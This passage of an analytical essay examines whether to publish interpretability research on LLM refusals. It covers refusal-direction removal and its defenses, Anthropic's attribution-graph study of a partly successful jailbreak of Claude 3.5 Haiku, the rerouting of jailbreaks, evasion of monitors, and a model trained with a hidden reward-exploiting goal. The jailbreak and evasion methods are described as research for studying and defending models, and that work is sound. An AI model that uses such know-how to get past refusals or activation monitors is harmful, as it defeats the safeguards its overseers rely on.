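Within months, researchers at Meta and two universities turned the finding into a training method. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that several kinds of adversarial prompt work partly by suppressing the refusal direction. They therefore imitated these attacks during training by suppressing the direction themselves, and trained the model to refuse anyway. This takes much less computation than searching for new adversarial prompts, and it made three models considerably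 more resistant to a wide range of attacks. The method is probably the clearest benefit of publishing the finding so far, because it also protects models against people who can only type prompts.

Other defenses are meant to stop people from removing refusals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense* trained models to give longer, more detailed refusals, and the models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after abliteration. The training lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 0.5% to 1.3%. Abliteration damaged the protected models' other abilities more than those of ordinary models, which may suit a defender, since the attacker ends up with a worse model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses* simulated the attack during training and cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%.

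Developers can apply some defenses to a finished model, as in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026). In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edited the weights to make the refusal direction harder to find. After an attack, the protected version of Llama 3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the unprotected one. Gemma 2 9B gained 14.70 points, but it produced harmful output about as often as before and lost more of its usefulness.

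These results are hard to compare because, as *INSEP* points out, researchers have tested each defense against at most one way of removing refusals. A low harm score can also mislead. One defense in *INSEP* scored well after an attack only because the model then refused everything, including harmless requests.

A developer could also use directions in activations to monitor requests. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful, so monitoring the harmfulness direction might catch attacks that monitoring the refusal direction would miss. This helps only when the developer or another company runs the model, because someone running their own copy can leave the monitor out.

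### The argument that repair costs usefulness

Telling developers about a flaw before telling the public is most useful if the developers can fix it. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that a complete fix may be impossible without making a model less useful.

Their argument concerns "refusal-escape directions", which are ways of changing a model's input, whereas the refusal direction is a pattern in its activations. A small change along a refusal-escape direction moves the model from refusing toward answering, but leaves the harm that it detects in the request the same. Suppose that a model's tendency to answer is

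answer score = −3h + s

where h is the harm that the model detects and s is something irrelevant, such as writing style. Raising s makes an answer more likely without changing h, so an attacker can use it to escape a refusal. To close this route, the developer must make the score depend on h alone for harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues show that each refusal-escape direction is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the model. Some come from fixed features of the design, such as steps that rescale activations, and training cannot simply set these contributions to zero. Another arises when something other than detected harm affects whether the model answers or refuses. The most flexible parts of the model must cancel all of these contributions on harmful requests, but they must also produce good answers to harmless ones.

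Let E be the combined action of the flexible parts, as a function of the input. A complete repair requires E to equal E_h, the action that cancels every escape direction, on a region of harmful inputs. Preserving the model's usefulness requires E to equal E_b on a region of harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues assume that these functions are analytic, a strong form of smoothness under which a function's values on one small region determine its values throughout the connected space around it. For example, a polynomial that equals zero throughout a short interval must equal zero everywhere. If E matches E_h on the harmful inputs, it must therefore match E_h on the harmless ones too, so it cannot match E_b there unless E_h and E_b are the same function.

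The proof is sound, but it depends on both requirements being exact. An analytic function can come extremely close to meeting two very different requirements. For example, 1/(1 + e^(−20x)) is analytic, yet it stays below 0.00005 when x is less than −0.5 and above 0.99995 when x is greater than 0.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that weakening the escape directions may be enough in practice, and the theorem doesn't establish how much usefulness the model would then lose.

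They also acknowledge that they have not proved that E_h and E_b differ in every real model, though it would be surprising if the two were identical. Some models send different inputs through different internal modules, and the smoothness assumption holds only among inputs that take the same route. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that routes harmful and harmless requests differently. It also doesn't cover a separate filter that checks the model's answers.

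The experiments do little to fill these gaps. Chen and colleagues studied successful jailbreaks on five open-weight models and found that refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift from refusing to answering. But they let detected harm vary along only one of many thousands of directions and treated everything else as escape, so most of the shift would probably have counted as escape whatever its cause. They say future work should compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones and test whether weakening the escape directions prevents jailbreaks.

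The defenses described above suggest that partial repairs can take fairly little effort, at least against the attacks that researchers have tried. Advance notice could therefore be worthwhile even if no repair is complete. With an open-weight model, though, it would mainly help protect the next version, since downloaded copies stay as they are.

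## Anthropic's published study of refusals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Unlike the models in the last section, Claude 3.5 Haiku has weights that only Anthropic can access. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described what happens inside the model when it refuses a request and when a jailbreak delays the refusal. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, came out in March 2025, when Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight production model.

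### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from one particular prompt to the next word of its reply. It is a sensitivity map for a single prompt, with internal features in place of features of the wording. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model. For Haiku, it worked as follows:

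1. The researchers trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's neurons using 30 million features, many of which have a meaning that people can recognize. Only a few are active at a time.
2. They ran a prompt and recorded the active features. Wherever the replacement model's activations differed from Haiku's, they added an "error node", which makes up the difference but has no readable meaning. They copied Haiku's attention, the process that moves information between words, and held it fixed.
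3. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered other features and the probability of the next word. The features and the effects form the points and links of the graph.
4. They removed the weak links and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They returned to Haiku itself, suppressed or strengthened a group of features, and checked whether the other features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

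In one simple test, the researchers prompted Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

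Step 5 is a weaker check than it may seem because the technique holds some activations in place, which forces certain effects to agree with the graph whatever Haiku would otherwise do. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to changes in Haiku's output.

### Ordinary refusals

Haiku will write an advertisement for either of two common cleaning products, but it refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. An outsider could discover this behavior by sending prompts. The graphs add an account of how the danger leads Haiku to refuse.

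Lindsey and colleagues found two main kinds of feature behind refusals. Some respond to a particular danger, such as hacking, and are active mostly in ordinary text. These feed into more general "harmful request" features, which are active mostly in conversations with a user and lead to the refusal. When the researchers built features using only text from the first stage of training, very few concerned refusal. They suggest that a model first learns about many separate dangers and later training connects these to a general category of harmful requests.

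Lindsey and colleagues also made graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that repeatedly influenced refusals. The features fell loosely into groups by meaning, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test. The results were consistent with the refusal direction found in open-weight models, but they think that direction may represent harm in general.

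Haiku uses a different mechanism when it declines a question because it doesn't know the answer. "Can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names or topics suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, Haiku confidently named a sport for a person it had no information about. But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make it decline a question about Michael Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

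### Why one jailbreak delayed refusal

The jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues studied only partly worked. The prompt left out the dangerous word, and Haiku had to assemble it from other words and answer immediately. Haiku began to give dangerous information, then refused after one sentence.

The graph suggested that Haiku had no internal representation of the whole word until it had written it, which would mean it had not worked out the word beforehand and then overlooked the danger. Separate features each contributed a piece of the word. Haiku had roughly a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, which fits this explanation.

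Haiku still did not refuse once the word appeared. Features for the dangerous subject and for a request for instructions were both active, but Haiku had not combined them until it restated the request in its own reply. To test this, the researchers activated a feature for the combined idea as soon as the word appeared, which could make Haiku refuse immediately. Strengthening more general features for the word raised the chance of refusal to no more than 6%.

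By then Haiku was in the middle of a sentence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes the delay partly to a tension between safety and grammatical coherence. Some features promoted finishing the sentence, and Haiku refused at the start of the next one. Lindsey and colleagues then altered the prompt to postpone the sentence break, which made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. They give one example and no success rates, so we don't know how much more effective it became.

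The graph leaves out an important part of this mechanism. Haiku still refused when the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence but held attention fixed, and it kept complying when they let attention change as well. The new sentence therefore seems to trigger the refusal largely through attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

### How much the method missed

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs leave out both attention and inactive features, so they can show what produced a harmful answer without showing why the model didn't start to refuse.

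The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand a good graph within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* that an expert needed several hours to analyze a prompt of only tens of words, and that Anthropic did not know how to extend the method to much longer prompts.

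A developer can use the method to look for problems that a model's replies conceal. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the systems that score models during training. A feature representing those biases was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only one of 100 when the same text was not formatted as a conversation. Suppressing such features cut the probability of one telltale behavior from about 48% to 12%. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the hidden goal in this test. For real audits, they warn of a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the relevant computation, so finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

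Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a follow-up in which a graph helped researchers discover a behavior but not explain it. They traced a failed jailbreak that spelled out the dangerous word letter by letter. They had expected Haiku to refuse it for the same reason as a direct request, but the part of the prompt asking for instructions hardly mattered in the graph. This suggested that Haiku would also refuse a harmless question written the same way. It did, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked for something dangerous.

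Ordinary prompts were enough to confirm this false refusal. But when the researchers looked for its cause, they mostly reached error nodes. They also found that some feature descriptions were misleading because the example texts behind them were too narrow.

### What an outsider could use

Anthropic put interactive versions of the main study's graphs online, so anyone can see which features were active on the published prompts. Tracing a new prompt or changing a feature requires the model's weights.

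| Finding about Haiku | What anyone can test by sending prompts | What requires the weights |
|---|---|---|
| It did not represent a hidden word before writing it | Whether disguising a subject delays refusal | Which features are active at each word |
| Its refusal waited for a new sentence | Whether refusals tend to follow sentence breaks | How attention contributes to the delay |
| It refused a harmless question containing a spelled-out word | Whether it refuses other questions written this way | Which features cause the refusal |

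An attacker probably learned little from the study's general lessons, because the weaknesses were already broadly known. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier research showing that disguised requests could get past safety training and that models that had begun to comply tended to continue. The jailbreak was also fragile, since changing one word made Haiku likely to refuse partway through its first sentence.

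The sentence-break experiment is more worrying because an internal finding led to a better prompt that anyone could type. But an attacker who has that prompt does not need the graph behind it. Lindsey and colleagues printed the prompt's wording in full, and for people without the weights, it was more useful than the feature-level detail.

The study's account of refusals and jailbreaks does not discuss misuse or state whether Anthropic had repaired the weakness. It lists as an open question whether a certain kind of phrasing is a generally effective jailbreaking strategy. Outside researchers, including Arditi and Nanda from the refusal-direction study, commented on an early version, but the acknowledgments do not mention a review of risks. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic considered the risk and judged it small, which would be reasonable for a partly effective jailbreak of a familiar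 kind.

### Attribution graphs for a model anyone can inspect

Outsiders can do the white-box work themselves on an open-weight model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Circuit-Tracer, an open-source program that computes attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website that displays them for selected models. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used Circuit-Tracer to trace a small Gemma model on a single graphics processor.

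Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, applied the idea to jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-chat. They paired each of 30 attack prompts with a harmless prompt and compared the two graphs. One of their measures follows paths through the graph. The score of a path is the product of the strengths of its links:

A = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₘ

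The change in a path between the two prompts is

R = |A(attack) − A(harmless)| / A(harmless)

For example, a path with links of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.2. If the second link falls to 0.1 under attack, the score falls to 0.05 and R is 0.75. The "rerouting" measure is the average of R over the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph.

Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. The table shows how each measure correlated with success.

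| Difference between the two graphs | Correlation with success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall difference in features | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 |
| Number of suppressed features | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 |
| Number of newly active features | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 |
| Rerouting of paths | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around a model's safeguards instead of switching them off, but four successes are too few to support this. They report that only the interval for rerouting excludes zero, but the first two intervals in the table also exclude it, even though the corresponding tests were not significant (p = 0.264 and 0.503). The paired prompts also differed in subject, so their graphs would have differed even if jailbreaks had no special mechanism. One pair, for example, compared a question about photosynthesis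 with an order to ignore training.

The causal test gave no support either. The researchers switched off the three features that had emerged most strongly in each successful attack, and the model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. They infer that the attacks work through many features at once, which is possible, but they may have chosen the wrong features.

The study's replacement model also left much unexplained. Its predictions nearly matched the original model's when it included error nodes, which are meant to ensure that match. Removing them raised the average gap between the two sets of predictions from 0.0014 to about 47, on a scale where zero means identical.

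In the two successes that Wagle and colleagues describe, the prompt moved from a harmless subject to a harmful one through a linking idea, while direct orders to ignore safety training never worked. This is the result most useful to an attacker, and anyone could have found it without a graph by counting the replies.

### Public feature dictionaries

A feature dictionary is the set of features that a sparse autoencoder or similar tool has learned for a model. Building one takes a lot of computing power, so a published dictionary spares outsiders much of the computation that white-box research requires. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *Gemma Scope* for releasing Google DeepMind's dictionaries, which cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. They hoped the release would make more ambitious safety research possible outside industry.

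Google had separately defended releasing the models themselves. *Gemma 2* (2024) predicts a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape", given the number of larger and more powerful open models. That argument does not necessarily apply to dictionaries, because a more powerful model might not have a public dictionary.

McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, report that the interpretability company Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B before releasing its dictionaries. These figures include "dead" features that never activate, so they don't measure how many features were harmful. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which came from the chat logs used to build the dictionaries. Goodfire says it also filtered out features associated with malicious behavior and explicit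 material. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features.

McGrath and colleagues did not think that releasing dictionaries for the leading open models of December 2024 would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because those models were not capable enough. The following month, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* released the filtered dictionaries for download, covering one layer of each model, to speed up interpretability research. It listed stronger protection against jailbreaks as one promising use.

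Goodfire had also screened what users sent and received through its own service, but it could not screen what people did with a downloaded file. Neuronpedia later made the 70B dictionary searchable, with machine-written labels for its features.

Withholding a feature removes a convenient control but leaves the behavior in the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train another dictionary, and Goodfire trained its own on a published collection of a million conversations. Someone who only wants to remove refusals can use the refusal direction and does not need a dictionary. The filtering probably stopped casual users from finding disturbing features, but it would hardly have slowed a capable attacker.

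### Disclosures about newer models in 2026

Alibaba's Qwen team made a broader release in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team presents them as tools for improving models as well as studying them. A user can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's activation, d is the feature's direction, and α is positive to strengthen the feature or negative to weaken it. In one example, suppressing a Chinese-language feature removed Chinese words that had been mixed into an English reply. The operation is the same for a refusal feature.

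The Qwen team also looked for features of toxic text that existing data rarely or never activated, then generated training examples to fill the gaps. Alibaba Cloud reports that this made the training data about 15 times as efficient. A list of such gaps could help an attacker guess where safety training has little coverage, though the attacker would still have to test whether the model refuses less often there.

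In its model card for one of the dictionaries, Qwen prohibits using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes or to produce harmful content, and threatens violators with loss of authorization and legal liability. The card does not mention removing any features. This rule may deter companies that could be sued, but Qwen is unlikely to notice what an anonymous user does with a downloaded copy.

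Anthropic has continued to publish findings about Claude without releasing the model's weights. On its website, Anthropic describes later research that found a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that do not appear in its output.

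## The argument over publishing interpretability research

Anthropic, Goodfire and Qwen each chose a different limit on what to release. Researchers have argued over such choices for years, but much of the argument was about dangers other than jailbreaks, so its conclusions may not apply here.

### Whether a published result helps attackers or defenders more

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from software security, where researchers usually warn a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on ideas from software security. A University of Washington team that published Grover, a model built to write fake news, argued that attackers could easily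 build their own model, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that secrecy does not work.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that lessons from software would hold for AI. They set out what determines whether publishing research in any field helps attackers more than defenders.

Publishing research gives attackers an advantage only if they can use it and would not have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other. Some papers contain everything needed for an attack, while others require a lot of extra work. Knowledge meant for defense can also help attackers, since the design of a detector shows how to avoid it. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

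Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Fifty could find a certain weakness themselves, and 700 could not use a research paper about it. Publishing the paper helps the other 250. If someone then turns the paper into a program that 900 of the 1,000 can run, the number helped rises to 850.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication by the most capable attackers alone, and the case of the refusal direction supports their warning. The demand that surprised Nanda probably came largely from people in the Goldilocks zone, a group that grew after others wrote good software and tutorials.

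To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how cheaply it can reach everyone who needs it. Software does well on the last two points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks do badly on both points. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publishing nuclear weapons research helps defenders even less, because the blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

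Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses AI can exploit were often hard to fix, like those of locks and unlike those of software, because AI can imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can remove the habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not an overall case for secrecy.

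That reasoning concerns AI as a weapon against people. In a jailbreak, the AI model is the target, and the same questions have different answers. A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, as with a website, but the change is less likely than a software patch to remove the flaw, since retraining against known prompts leaves others that work. An open-weight model is more like the locks, except that attackers also hold copies and have no reason to replace them. If the same weakness were found in a hosted model and an open-weight one, there could therefore be good reasons to publish only the finding about the hosted model.

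The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists many open questions about how to shift the balance toward defense.

### The 2023 debate was about faster AI

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a model's behavior from its internal computations, as the studies of refusal inside open-weight models and Claude 3.5 Haiku do. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether publishing it would advance AI capabilities faster than alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. People who understand a system can usually improve it. Anthropic's research on "induction heads", components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, had motivated two recent papers on improving models. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that most progress in AI had instead come from broad insights and trial and error, but they expected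 the risk to grow as interpretability improved.

They also saw strong reasons to publish. Alignment probably needs many people building on each other's work, newcomers can't read private documents, and researchers check their findings more carefully when they expect an audience. As a compromise, they proposed sharing work that might greatly advance capabilities with a few trusted people and organizations first, and publishing low-risk work widely. They treated specialist forums and public preprints as intermediate options between a private document and a major conference. They advised caution by default because nobody can take back a publication. They also warned that a record of harmless publications offers little reassurance, because a few findings have most of the impact and five harmless minor papers reveal little about a major one.

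In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) encouraged researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. But if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference to safety, Soares expected it to produce serious capability gains first, and thought the research would have to become private before then. Soares wanted a network across organizations whose members would share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

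1a3orn, a pseudonymous reader, replied that secrecy would do more harm than Soares acknowledged. Interpretability consists partly of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. Neither side had measurements that could settle the question, and Soares presented the argument mainly as a reminder that the tradeoff exists.

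Both proposals mainly guard against developers who would use a finding to build stronger AI. With a jailbreak, the developer is usually the first person to tell, so a group of trusted readers chosen to limit one danger could be exactly the wrong group for the other. Delaying publication can also give a developer time to fix a jailbreak, whereas it only postpones a capability gain.

The researchers Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan printed, said that work too harmful to publish is often not worth doing. That argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a report that only the developer reads can still lead to a fix.

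Hobbhahn and Chan worried most about fundamental insights into how networks work, less about probes, and very little about finding one more circuit, meaning a group of connected components that performs a task. For jailbreaks, the order is nearly reversed. A general theory of how networks store information may not help someone get past a refusal, but knowing which circuit produces refusals in a deployed model might, and so might knowing the details of a probe that monitors its users.

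The evidence since 2023 on the original fear about capabilities is mixed. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that interpretability would become too dangerous to publish as soon as it became useful. In a later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël called that claim basically wrong, judging that sparse autoencoders would probably not boost capabilities much even if they became useful, but was still unsure whether interpretability already helps capabilities. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts counts the long study of attention in language models as interpretability and credits it with numerous fundamental improvements, though some of that work was informal analysis. Even if Soares was right about capabilities, keeping a study of refusals closed needs a separate argument.

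### The defender's advantage and its critics

Hobbhahn had earlier argued in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) that most interpretability research favors safety. The argument starts with an example from biosecurity. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without requiring anyone to make a dangerous virus, whereas creating a new virus to study defenses is certain to create a danger and may not lead to any protection.

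Hobbhahn thought that a general interpretability tool was more like the vaccine. Researchers can use it on existing models, including small ones, and during training, before deployment. A developer who sees something dangerous can act on it immediately, but using the same information to make a model more capable takes further work. Hobbhahn also thought that alignment needs this understanding more than capabilities do. Trial and error can raise a model's test scores, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model is deceiving its testers.

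Peter S. Park replied that the advantage could disappear if an AI system were trained on the research. A misaligned model trained on the whole internet might learn how a published tool works, what researchers expect it to show, and how to manipulate the result. Park suggested keeping such tools offline. Barez and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that capable models could learn to compute in ways that published methods cannot detect, but they report no case of it. Another critic, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, doubted that anyone could separate the knowledge needed to steer AI from the knowledge needed to strengthen it, just as quantum mechanics can't be neatly divided into knowledge for reactors and knowledge for bombs.

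Defenders have a head start on jailbreaks only when the model's weights are closed. The developer can then use a finding about the model's activations directly, for example by suppressing the refusal direction during training, as Yu and colleagues did with other models, while an outsider must first turn the finding into a prompt. If the weights are open, the outsider can change the activations too.

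Hobbhahn made an exception for understanding one specific phenomenon very well, which might give defenders almost no advantage. A detailed map of how one model refuses requests is an example, though the tool that produced the map might still help defenders more than attackers.

### What Barez and colleagues recommend

In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues classed malicious use of interpretability as a current risk. They described how a published analysis of the circuit behind refusals could help attackers "who have model access" write requests that don't activate that circuit. Attackers could similarly avoid activating the features that a monitor tracks.

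How serious this is depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can only send prompts sees whether the model refused but not which circuit was active, so they can get ideas from the analysis but can test them only by sending more prompts. Someone with the weights can test every wording privately, but if they only want harmful answers, they can simply remove the refusals from their own copy. The published circuit is most useful for attacking somebody else's system, such as a product that runs an open-weight model behind a monitor. The attacker can search on a private copy and send the product only the requests most likely to get through.

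Barez and colleagues ask researchers to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behavior and to withhold them when warranted. They also ask researchers to work with developers to fix failures in deployed models before publishing detailed accounts of them. They recommend that developers combine several independent safeguards of different kinds.

They reject this as an argument against open interpretability research. They say that advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attackers and defenders, and that openness lets outsiders replicate results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. Their caution therefore applies to particular publications about particular systems.

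This is a sensible standard, but it leaves the hardest cases to judgment. The recommendations set no deadline for the developer and give no guidance for researchers when a repair is impossible. Anthropic's study of Haiku met part of the standard automatically because its researchers worked for the developer, but readers could not tell whether anyone had repaired the weakness.

Some researchers do not accept that there is a risk to weigh. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) answers a standard checklist question about safeguards for high-risk releases by saying that interpretability work poses no such risks. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) justifies releasing its sparse autoencoders more narrowly, on the grounds that they belong to small and medium-sized models and have "no demonstrated dual-use risk". New evidence could change that second answer, but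 exempting the whole subject is hard to defend after people used the refusal direction to stop models from refusing harmful requests.

### Whether attackers already know

Researchers who publish attacks often say the ideas are already public. Wagle and colleagues say so about the attack strategies they studied. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken during long conversations, gives the same reason for not notifying Anthropic, Google or OpenAI before publication. Both studies still withheld prompts that worked well.

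There is no contradiction if attackers know the strategy but not the exact wording. The argument for not telling developers is weaker, because a developer may know that a strategy exists without knowing that its newest model is vulnerable to it.

Both studies support the claim by citing earlier papers, which show what researchers know. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) has better evidence. It examines how people manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, and found companies already selling such services. For a jailbreak, similar evidence might be a dated forum post, an advertisement or a developer's log of real attacks. It would also have to match the details of the publication, since an advertisement for "jailbreaks" does not show that attackers have a map of which features matter.

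Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing a result is harmless because someone else will probably publish it anyway, or because it adds only a little to the literature. They think researchers should ignore both considerations and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise each small addition looks harmless. This reasoning is persuasive for papers that nobody has written yet, but less so for papers already in circulation, because no rule adopted now can withdraw them.

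### Kerckhoffs's principle and the limits of secrecy

A second defense of publication is that secrecy fails anyway. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote on military codes, argued that a cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, because many people have to know the design and replacing it is slow, while users can change a short key as soon as it leaks. Cryptographers therefore publish their ciphers and invite others to break them.

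A language model's safeguards have no equivalent of a secret key. Whether the model refuses a request depends on billions of parameters, nobody knows all the inputs on which it fails, and anyone who finds one can get past the safeguards. Today's models violate Kerckhoffs's principle because their safeguards would fail if every input that defeats them were published. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) instead argues that language models violate the principle because they are mostly black boxes, but a secret design can satisfy it if the system would stay secure once the design was exposed.

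The principle is therefore good advice on how to build and test a safeguard. Barez and colleagues apply it, without naming it, when they suggest testing a system against adversaries who know its safeguards fully. But publishing a list of failures can still do harm when the system has already fallen short. Keeping the list secret only delays attackers, but the delay could be long enough to repair the system.

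According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), security experts largely reject "security through obscurity" because it is hard to maintain, gives a false sense of safety and conflicts with scientific openness. Researchers could measure how hard it is to maintain by recording how often independent testers find the same unpublished jailbreak and how long they take. The replication of GPT-2 by two master's students, which critics of OpenAI cited as proof that withholding was futile, is weak evidence here because the students knew what they were trying to build, unlike someone looking for an unannounced jailbreak.

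Software security provides some evidence that the timing of disclosure matters. Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had exploited more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. The figure covers only widely exploited flaws, so it is weak evidence about the average flaw, but it suggests that patches for the worst flaws should be ready before the flaws are announced.

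### What scrutiny and repair require

Outsiders cannot check a result without enough detail to reproduce it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods were too inconsistent to compare. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers proposed three successive explanations of how small networks learn an algebraic task, and each new one showed that the earlier work was incomplete.

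These cases support publishing methods in full, but they do not show that the public needs working jailbreaks. For example, readers could tell from the published totals alone that the count of failing cells in Munshi and colleagues' study was impossible.

Checking a judge requires reading the prompts and replies. Chouldechova and colleagues could find mislabeled requests only by reading them. *ADVERSA* offers its full materials to researchers who ask. Others can then check the work without a general release, but the author can choose who does so. The case for open release would be stronger if outsiders had found important errors that researchers with private access had missed.

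Withholding attack code also hinders defenders. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found no usable code for 36% of them. A defender who wants to test a system against one of those attacks must first rebuild the attack, and an attacker may do so sooner. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that half withheld their code or prompts. In those papers, withholding was the only concrete countermeasure it detected. Researchers who keep an attack secret could still tell defenders how to resist it.

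The value of advance notice also depends on whether developers can fix the problems reported to them. The survey by Lent and colleagues offers almost no evidence on this, because none of the 80 papers said that its researchers had notified a developer before publishing. Many tested old or self-trained models, for which there may have been nobody useful to notify, but the papers on newer commercial models did not mention notifying developers either.

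The results described earlier suggest that partial repairs are feasible but complete ones are difficult. Replaying the reported prompts after a repair is too easy a test, as Rainbow Teaming showed. A fair test would include a new search for attack prompts and check that the model still answers harmless requests. If the repair fails this test, the developer of a hosted model can at least watch for the attack while working on a better repair.

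### Methods, summaries, maps and working examples

Much of the disagreement shrinks when different kinds of publication are considered individually. Shevlane and Dafoe separate basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, each of which helps different people. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends deciding what to release based on how severe a weakness is, how well it transfers, how easily attackers can use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch it. It distinguishes material that merely documents a weakness from material that substantially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

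For behavioral sensitivity maps, four kinds of material matter most.

| Material | What defenders and other researchers gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A way to repeat the study and test new models | A way to search any model they can reach |
| Summary results | A comparison of models and a sense of which problems are worst | A hint about which model or type of attack to try |
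| Full maps | Evidence that many failures share a cause, and a way to check the analysis | A shorter search on the mapped model |
| Working examples | Proof of the failure, and replies for checking the judge | An attack they can copy |

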